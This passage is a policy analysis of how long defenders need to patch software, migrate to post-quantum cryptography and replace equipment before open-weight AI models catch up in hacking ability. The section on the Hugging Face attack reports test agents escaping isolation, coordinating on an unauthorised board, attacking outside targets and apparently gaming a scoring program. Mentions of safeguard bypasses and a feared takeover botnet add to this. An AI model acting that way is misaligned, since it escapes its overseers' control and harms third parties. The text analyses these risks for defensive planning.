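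AI could shorten this stage by attacking more proposals in more ways. A successful attack is easy to check because it recovers the secret key. But failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, so committees would still have to decide how many months without a successful attack are enough. AI could also help with the 25 months of drafting and consultation. Halving that period would have brought the standards forward by about a year, or 14% of the total time, if reviewers could have read and answered the drafts twice as fast.

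Governments have since set dates for the change, most of them well before anyone is sure of needing it.

| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| American national security systems | New purchases must generally support the new methods from January 2027 |
| Australia | Stop using the old methods by the end of 2030 |
| European Union roadmap | High-risk systems by the end of 2030, as many others as feasible by 2035 |
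| United Kingdom | Plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| NIST's draft plan of November 2024 | Discourage common old methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035 |
| Google and Cloudflare | Their own systems by 2029 |

The companies announced their date in spring 2026. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, includes signatures as well as key agreement in its target.

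### Why both ends have to change

A browser starts a connection by listing the methods it knows, and the server picks one. If the server doesn't know ML-KEM, the two fall back on an old method. When a share b of browsers and a share s of servers have upgraded, and upgraded browsers are no likelier than others to visit upgraded servers, the share of connections with protection is

b × s

so 80% of browsers and 50% of servers protect only 40% of connections.

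Adoption has been fast where a few companies control both ends of a connection. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the traffic it received from people, rather than automated programs, used quantum-resistant key agreement. In April 2026 it reported that the share was over 65%. A handful of companies make nearly all the browsers, which update themselves, and Cloudflare runs the servers. Cloudflare's connections to the websites' own machines are further behind because thousands of separate owners have to upgrade those machines. The figures for traffic from people are therefore a poor guide to adoption in a hospital's private network or a factory.

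Even the easy part of the change broke some connections. An ML-KEM key of the usual size is 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for the method it replaces. When Google turned on an early version by default in Chrome in 2024, the browser's opening message no longer fitted into one packet of data. Some servers and firewalls had been built to handle only a one-packet message, and they dropped the connection. AI agents could find such faults in advance by testing many combinations of browser, firewall and server, but the owners of the faulty equipment would still have to install the repairs.

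### Certificates, validation and old devices

Signatures are harder to replace than key agreement. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust for this purpose. Before websites can switch, browser makers have to agree on a format, authorities have to create new keys in secure hardware, and auditors have to check them. The new signatures are also large. A typical web connection carries five signatures and two public keys. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new signature standard, these total nearly 15 kilobytes. That would slow ordinary browsing, so Google and Cloudflare are testing a more compact kind of certificate. In early 2026 the main browsers still did not accept quantum-resistant certificates from ordinary public websites.

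The benefits also arrive at different times. New key agreement protects a connection as soon as both ends use it. A new certificate protects nobody until browsers stop accepting the old kind, because an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old certificate for the same website. If the last 5% of website owners have not upgraded, browser makers must either delay protection for everyone else or cut those websites off from their visitors.

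American federal agencies face another wait, because the encryption they use to protect sensitive data has to be in a validated cryptographic module, a piece of software or hardware that has passed a government check. The maker pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and reviewers at NIST and its Canadian partner then examine the laboratory's report. In 2025 makers and laboratories commonly described waits of more than a year for a certificate, and sometimes nearly two. Adding a new algorithm to a validated module generally requires another review.

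NIST's automated system already does part of this work by sending test inputs to a maker's implementation of an algorithm and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. The slow part is the human review of everything around the algorithm, such as how the module stores keys and what it does after an error. If AI helps makers submit modules faster than reviewers can check them, this queue will grow, as Glasswing's did. NIST has tried to shorten the wait with interim certificates, which involve less review and expire after two years instead of five. It is also working to automate more of the evidence. AI could help considerably there by checking reports for gaps before a reviewer opens them, but agencies want the certificate because somebody independent takes responsibility for it.

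The move to post-quantum cryptography will take longer for devices that stay in use for many years. A car or an electricity meter may check the signature on its updates with a key that was permanently fixed in a chip at the factory. If a quantum computer can break that kind of key, an attacker could use one to sign a false update, and the owner could not change the key remotely. Replacing the hardware would require parts and crews, the same constraints that delayed the removal of Huawei equipment. Makers can avoid this problem in new devices by adopting post-quantum signatures now. If they wait another year, the vulnerable devices they sell in that time could remain in use until the 2040s.

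### Local repairs and common standards

Most Year 2000 repairs did not need this kind of agreement. An office could change its own payroll program however it liked. If it exchanged data with an organisation that had not finished its repairs, it could install a "bridge", a small program that added or removed the century digits in the dates they exchanged. GAO expected agencies to need these bridges because their data suppliers might not finish until 1999.

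Cryptography has only a partial equivalent. A company can put a new server in front of an old one, so that customers' messages cross the internet with quantum-resistant protection, but the connection between the two servers still relies on the old method. Both ends of a connection must do the same mathematics, so no program can translate at one end alone.

AI can take on a good deal of the work of coordination:

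- It can draft standards, compare national versions and point out where two of them conflict. It can also translate. In 1999 national coordinators found that they had to produce readable reports in English before foreign media and economic bodies would take notice.
- It can test products from different makers against each other, day and night, and trace each failure to one of them.
- It can scan public servers and report which countries or industries are behind. Systems inside private networks need their owners' permission.

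All of this would have helped the Center, whose members wanted the same result. But governments do not want entirely the same thing from encryption, because each wants its own messages to be safe while its intelligence agencies want to read other people's. Trust is low for good reason. In 2014 NIST withdrew a method for generating random numbers after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had put a secret weakness in it. South Korea has since run its own competition for quantum-resistant methods, and in 2025 China began asking for proposals for its own standards. French and German agencies recommend combining old and new methods in case the new ones fail, while the NSA does not require this.

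An AI system could describe these differences accurately in an afternoon and propose a compromise, but China and the American agencies would still have to decide whether to trust each other's standards. If they don't agree, makers can keep the connections working by supporting several standards in each product. That means more code to write and validate, and more places for mistakes.

AI might speed up some negotiations by finding a deal that everyone prefers but nobody had noticed. It might also help each side find more reasons to object. Nobody has reliably measured either effect, so planners have little basis for assuming that talks between governments will go faster.

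### Which countries may use the strongest models

Countries now have to negotiate over the tools for defence themselves. On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence rule for Mythos, and international access to Fable, the more widely used model, returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

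That interruption lasted 19 days, about 7% of a nine-month head start. The greater harm may be that other governments now have to plan for the next one. The French president warned that Europe could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe was an American ally, but it built its own system, Galileo, partly because America could deny access to its GPS signal.

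Reports suggest that the order followed the discovery of a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. The main argument for restricting the models is that one able to repair a power company's software can also be used to attack it, and a government cannot easily supervise what users abroad do with it. Before the order, Anthropic had widened access to organisations in over 15 countries, though not to firms controlled from China or Russia.

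The argument for wider access is that countries use the same software. Mosk, who compared firms with and without the model, warns that the restriction makes software security unequal between countries. This also affects users outside the excluded countries. For example, a hospital in Ohio may use laptops from Lenovo, one of the excluded Chinese firms, and would be safer if Lenovo found the flaws in its products sooner.

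Countries without access have several alternatives, all of them weaker. Few can afford to train a leading model, because the cost has been growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They can run an open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off once it is downloaded. In British and American government tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiating guarantees of access and sharing the cost of computing power within a region. They accept that basic failings such as unpatched systems still account for most successful break-ins, so many countries could gain more this year by installing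 the patches they already have.

Countries could also share what a model finds without sharing the model. An American company could scan a Chinese product, report the flaws privately and attach a patch for each. This would give the maker much of the benefit without giving anyone a tool for attack. However, since 2021 Chinese rules have required makers to report flaws in their products to the government within two days of learning about them, and American officials suspect that the Chinese government's hackers use the reports. The American government also keeps some flaws secret for its own intelligence work. Sending a tested patch with the report would leave less time for misuse, but the maker would still have to check the foreign code before releasing it.

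## How much the slow steps lengthen the head start defenders need

The delay varies from one defensive buildout to another. An office can install a browser update in an afternoon, while governments and companies take many years to change encryption standards. In the table, only the figures for Bun and open-source flaws come from work that AI did. The other speed-ups come from older tools or are assumptions.

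| Case | Faster step | Speed-up | Residual bottleneck | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun's move to Rust | Translating the code | About 33 times, by Sumner's estimate | Preparing a stable release | 98 days |
| Flaws in open-source software | Finding them | Nearly 38,000 candidates in seven months, with no earlier rate to compare | Triage and repair by maintainers | About four years to clear the open reports at the higher recorded rate |
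| A verified kernel like seL4 | Writing the proof | 100 times, assumed | Design and specification | About 2.5 person-years |
| Patches on company systems | Checking which machines a flaw affects | Not measured | Tests, approvals and maintenance windows | Median of 43 days for the whole job |
| Huawei equipment | Inventories and applications | Four times, assumed | Money, parts and crews | 52 months, with some projects unfinished |
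| A large transformer | Design | Ten weeks cut to zero, assumed | The factory queue and manufacture | At least 118 weeks |
| Moderna's vaccine | Design | Took three days without today's AI | Three phases of trials | 236 days |
| Year 2000 repair | Finding the affected code | About six times at one university, with 1990s tools | Testing | More than a year, by GAO's forecast |
| Post-quantum encryption | Attacking the proposed methods | Not measured | Public scrutiny, drafting, then upgrades at both ends | 81 months to a standard, then until about 2035 |

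These figures measure different things, so ranking them would be misleading. The four years is the time needed to clear a whole queue, and the seL4 figure is an amount of work, which several people could share.

The steps are also slow for different reasons. More money would have greatly shortened the Huawei programme, but it does less to speed up a vaccine trial that has to wait for infections. Approval was a smaller obstacle than people often assume, at least in an emergency, since the FDA's review of Moderna's vaccine took only about 5% of the time from viral sequence to authorisation.

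### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A health ministry wants to secure its hospitals' software, which would take 24 months without AI. AI speeds up the work on the code tenfold and the testing twofold.

| Step | Months without AI | Months with AI | Months if code work and testing were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code work | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Testing | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sign-off | 3 | 3 | 3 |
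| Installation | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Whole programme | 24 | 11.2 | 8 |

AI cuts the time the programme takes by more than half, but the ministry still needs a head start of 11.2 months. If sign-off and installation took no time, it would need only 3.2 months.

The hospitals also need new equipment, which takes 36 months to order, build and fit. The ministry can run this programme alongside the software work, so the longer of the two sets the date. It can also begin before the head start does. If D is the length of a programme and e is the number of months by which it begins early, then

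head start needed = the largest value of (D − e) among the parallel programmes

With no early start, the ministry needs 36 months. Full protection then arrives no sooner than it would have without AI, although the hospitals are safer once the software is in place. If the ministry orders the equipment 24 months early, it needs 12 months. Each additional month of early ordering reduces this by a month, until the order is 24.8 months early. Ordering even earlier doesn't help, because the software then takes longer than the remaining equipment work.

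The next table varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Months for the software | Months for everything, with equipment begun 24 months early |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 12 |
| Code work 100 times faster instead of ten | 10.1 | 12 |
| Code work only three times faster | 14 | 14 |
| Testing ten times faster | 9.6 | 12 |
| Sign-off in half the time | 9.7 | 12 |
| Installation in half the time | 8.7 | 12 |
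| A failure after sign-off forces a second round of testing and sign-off | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| The equipment arrives six months late | 11.2 | 18 |

The early order matters most, because without it the total is 36 months however soon the software is ready. Setbacks matter next most, since a second round of testing and sign-off adds five months, far more than coding a hundred times faster would save. Among the software steps, the ministry gains most by installing faster. If two of the five months of installation are spent finding out which machines each hospital has, staff could do that during the code work and testing, and the software would be ready in 9.2 months.

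The ministry should also plan for more time than the average timetable. If the software and the equipment each have an 80% chance of being ready within 12 months, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that both are ready is 64%. If a country has ten programmes, each with an 80% chance of finishing in time and with unrelated delays, the chance that all ten do is about 11%.

### How much head start defenders have

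Open-weight models give the clearest evidence on the head start in software, because anyone can download one and its developer cannot recall it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far these models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

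Those figures come from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated networks. In one attack, which had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks.

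Newer measurements cover GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. An October comparison in *Open-weight models*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability since January. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports results from ExploitBench, a set of exploit-writing tasks based on old flaws in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56.

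| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| Cyber skills (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Exploits for old Chrome flaws (Kumari) | GLM-5.3 | Under 5 |

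The last two rows give different end dates for Project Glasswing's head start. If ExploitBench is the right test, anyone could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview by the end of August, less than five months after the launch on 7 April. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 matched only closed models from early 2026, which came out before Mythos Preview. If the lag stayed at six to seven months, an open-weight model would have been expected to match Mythos Preview between early October and early November. On either measure, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in shared software still had no recorded patch when the head start ended or was about to end.

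The lag could be longer than these tests suggest. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an evaluation by Irregular, a security company. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 about eight months earlier. In a separate test of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the planted change, but that memory is much less useful for finding an unknown flaw. Irregular had seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so it is unclear how much this distorts the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate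 the general gap by almost a factor of two, though some private testers may have run the open models on services that made them perform worse.

The lag could also be shorter. AISI made little effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and it does not claim that the lag will hold after the jump that Mythos Preview represented. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also trailed the closed models but did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

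A lead over other companies is much shorter. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, after Mythos Preview. AISI dates the jump in both models to April 2026, so they were weeks apart. Defenders could then no longer rely on one company's safeguards, though not every attacker gained the same ability, because OpenAI can monitor how customers use GPT-5.5 and close accounts.

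With a head start of four to seven months, the ministry's software programme would finish 4.2 to 7.2 months late. The parts that AI sped up take 3.2 months, so they would finish in time. To finish everything within seven months, the ministry would have to cut sign-off and installation from eight months to 3.8, or to 0.8 to finish within four. The 98 days that Bun's team spent preparing a release would also fit within the head start, but a transformer ordered at the start would not arrive in time. The four-to-seven-month range applies only to hacking and general ability, so it is not a measure of how long a vaccine developer would have.

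### The attack on Hugging Face

Release dates are a poor guide to defenders' head start over agents that nobody controls, because agents can escape before their developer releases the model they run on. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-weight models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

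In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stresses that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The damage was small, but he says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began.

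This kind of attack can make the head start negative. If a developer finishes training a model in January and gives it to defenders in March, but agents running on it escape in February, the agents have the new capability a month before the defenders, who must rely on older tools until then. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, which AISI placed four to seven months behind the best closed models.

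The developer's great advantage is that it can switch the agents off as long as they run on its computers. That protection fails if the developer notices too late, or if the agents copy their model to machines elsewhere. Improving isolation and monitoring inside a few companies is a much smaller job than patching every hospital and needs no agreement from thousands of owners, so it makes sense to do this part of a buildout first.

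Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). This is one executive's worry, and he does not base it on a measured trend. On his timeline, the ministry's software programme would finish in time only if the danger came near the end of that period.

### Whether better AI can overcome the delays

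Some writers think the capability of defensive AI is not the main limit. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people can, would often fail to stop bad ones. His reasons are that attack can be easier than defence, people would not trust their own AGIs with enough power, and resources are limited. Law and the need for permission also restrain only the side that respects them. An escaped agent could break into a million computers to use them, but a defensive agent that broke into them to patch them would be committing a crime in most countries.

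A court can give that permission. In April 2021, a US court let the FBI delete hidden access points that attackers had left on hundreds of Microsoft Exchange servers, without first asking the owners. This was six weeks after Microsoft released patches, which the FBI did not install, so the servers stayed vulnerable until their owners acted. The case partly supports Byrnes. Officials could act on machines they did not own, but only slowly, in one country and for a narrow purpose.

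Byrnes thinks the only workable answers may be extreme, such as using force to prevent anyone from creating AGI, or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct. That conclusion depends on AI far more capable than the systems in the cases here. In these cases, faster permission would help without such measures. Requiring permission also protects people from defenders' mistakes, since an agent free to patch every computer in the world could repeat the CrowdStrike outage on a much larger scale.

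The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a calmer conclusion from similar delays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations adopt AI only as fast as people can change their habits, rules and ways of working, and that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and the work done in them. On this view, society will usually have time to adapt to AI's effects.

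The slow installation of patches fits their account of defenders. But their argument is less reassuring about attackers, who do not have to wait for a hospital to change how it works. Adoption can also be quick where a few companies control the whole process, as with quantum-resistant key agreement on the web.

Even if AI halved the length of the ministry's equipment programme, the programme would still take 18 months without an early start, more than twice the longest lag in the table. Those who expect AI to speed up industry as well argue that robots will take on more physical work and that the limits Amodei listed will loosen. Faster industry would help most in a buildout that lasts many years.

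Emergencies can also remove approvals, as the emergency authorisation of vaccines showed. If the ministry dropped sign-off altogether, its software would be ready in 8.2 months, still too late for a seven-month head start. The ministry would also lose a chance to catch a bad update. Governments tend to declare an emergency only when the harm is obvious, and much of the head start may be gone by then.

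In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Most legislation is that slow, but officials can forbid something quickly, as the American government did when it restricted foreign access to Mythos and Fable. A letter from the same officials could not have sped up the installation of antennas on towers.

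### Whether attackers face the same delays

In software, attackers skip most of the slow steps. They need no sign-off, maintenance window or agreement with other organisations, and a machine can check whether an exploit works. In one of Anthropic's tests, described by Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to make a working exploit. This took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM, so outside confirmation matters.

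In its October work, listed in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. For six releases, the model turned fixes into exploits that needed only one click from the victim, for about $1,000 each. Users could not have installed the fixes in time. For an open-source program, then, finding and fixing flaws faster can make users less safe for a while unless the developers also release the fixes faster or keep them private until release.

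Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, is more hopeful and says a system built to stop one attack can stop millions more. Both can be right, because a hospital is slow to adopt a new defence, while a cloud provider can install one for thousands of customers at once.

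*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes another disadvantage for defenders, who must secure many weaknesses while an attacker needs only one. If a hospital has 1,000 machines and patches 99% of them, an attacker who can check every machine will still find ten unpatched. The problem is worst inside a single network, where one break-in can lead to others. It is less severe across a country, because breaking into a dentist's computer does not give an attacker access to the power grid.

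Attackers face delays too. A thief has to move stolen money without the banks stopping the transfer. Someone who wants to spread a disease must do physical work that AI can plan but not replace. Even in software, GLM-5.3 failed at ten of Irregular's 13 attacks, and AISI notes that its simulated networks have no defenders responding. A new model will therefore not let an attacker break into everything within days. But a planner should not assume that an attack on a hospital takes as long to prepare as the hospital's defence, and a few weeks of delay for attackers would not cover the ministry's shortfall.

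### Starting the slow steps early

Defenders can do a lot before they know which flaw or disease they will face. They can list their machines, test their rollback procedures, agree who may shut down a service, and order equipment that takes years to arrive. Uganda's second vaccine trial, for example, began within days because the doses were already in the country.

Starting early has limits, because defenders can't write a patch until someone finds the flaw. In the ministry's case, starting 24 months early saves 24 months on equipment but no time on writing patches. Early work can also be wasted, for example when a stored part fits only a model that hospitals later stop using. The best steps to start early are slow ones that would help against many kinds of attack, such as inventories, which also speed up ordinary repairs.

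An early start can be worth the money even if the threat may never come. Suppose ordering the equipment now would cost an extra £50 million in storage and early replacement, and there is a 10% chance of an attack in which it would prevent £1 billion of damage. The expected saving is £100 million, so ordering now is worthwhile. If the chance is only 2%, the expected saving is £20 million and waiting is better. Nobody knows the true chance, so a finance ministry can easily choose the lower figure.

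### Using faster protections in the meantime

Temporary protections, such as isolating a server or filtering its traffic, can cover systems while the full repair goes on. If R is the time the full repair takes, H is the head start and k is the share of attacks that the temporary measure stops, the remaining danger is roughly that of

(R − H) × (1 − k)

months with no protection. With a head start of five months, the ministry's software needs cover for 6.2 months. A measure that stops 90% of attacks cuts the danger to that of 0.62 months, or about 19 days. If attackers learn to avoid the measure and it stops only half of them, the figure is 3.1 months.

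Without an early start, the equipment would need interim protection for 31 months. Even if isolation removed 90% of the risk, the remainder would equal 3.1 months with no protection, and attackers would have two and a half years to find a way around it. Isolation is therefore better suited to delays of months than of years, unless the hospital can work permanently without the connection.

### Slowing the development of new models

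The remaining option is to give defenders more time by developing AI more slowly. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to spend the time mainly on alignment, or getting models to act as their developers intend. That work would make attacks like the one on Hugging Face less likely, and defenders may have no head start against those. It would not patch hospitals' software.

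A slowdown that applies to everyone would let the rest of a buildout start early. The ministry could use two extra years to order equipment, cutting the remaining wait to 12 months. With a head start of four to seven months as well, the last equipment would still arrive five to eight months late. The extra time would help less with flaws that only a future model can find, because defenders would not have that model either.

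A slowdown by the leading companies alone could shorten the head start. Suppose a leader is due to reach a new capability in January and its followers in July, a head start of six months. If the leader waits until May and the followers carry on, the head start falls to two months. The followers might also slow down, since some train their models on the leaders' outputs. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants measures against such unauthorised copying, along with limits on selling advanced chips to China.

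Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

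Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this is far too little. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

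The disagreement is largely about how hard alignment is, which the cases here cannot settle, but they do help estimate how much time defenders need. A year or two would be enough for most of the software work in the ministry example, but not for its equipment or for changing encryption worldwide.

Reaching an agreement could also take longer than the delay it is meant to produce. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes how the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold China back. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of models for cyber risk do not seem to cover open models, which would leave a gap in the existing rules.

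A single company can act faster. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai decided to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. The safeguards may not last, because people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get round them (NIST, 2026), but the delay still added about a tenth to the head start over Mythos Preview, as measured on ExploitBench. If every developer of a leading open-weight model waited three months, AISI's range would rise to seven to ten months. A ministry that also halved its installation time would need 8.7 months for its software, so it would finish in time if the lag was in the upper part of that range.
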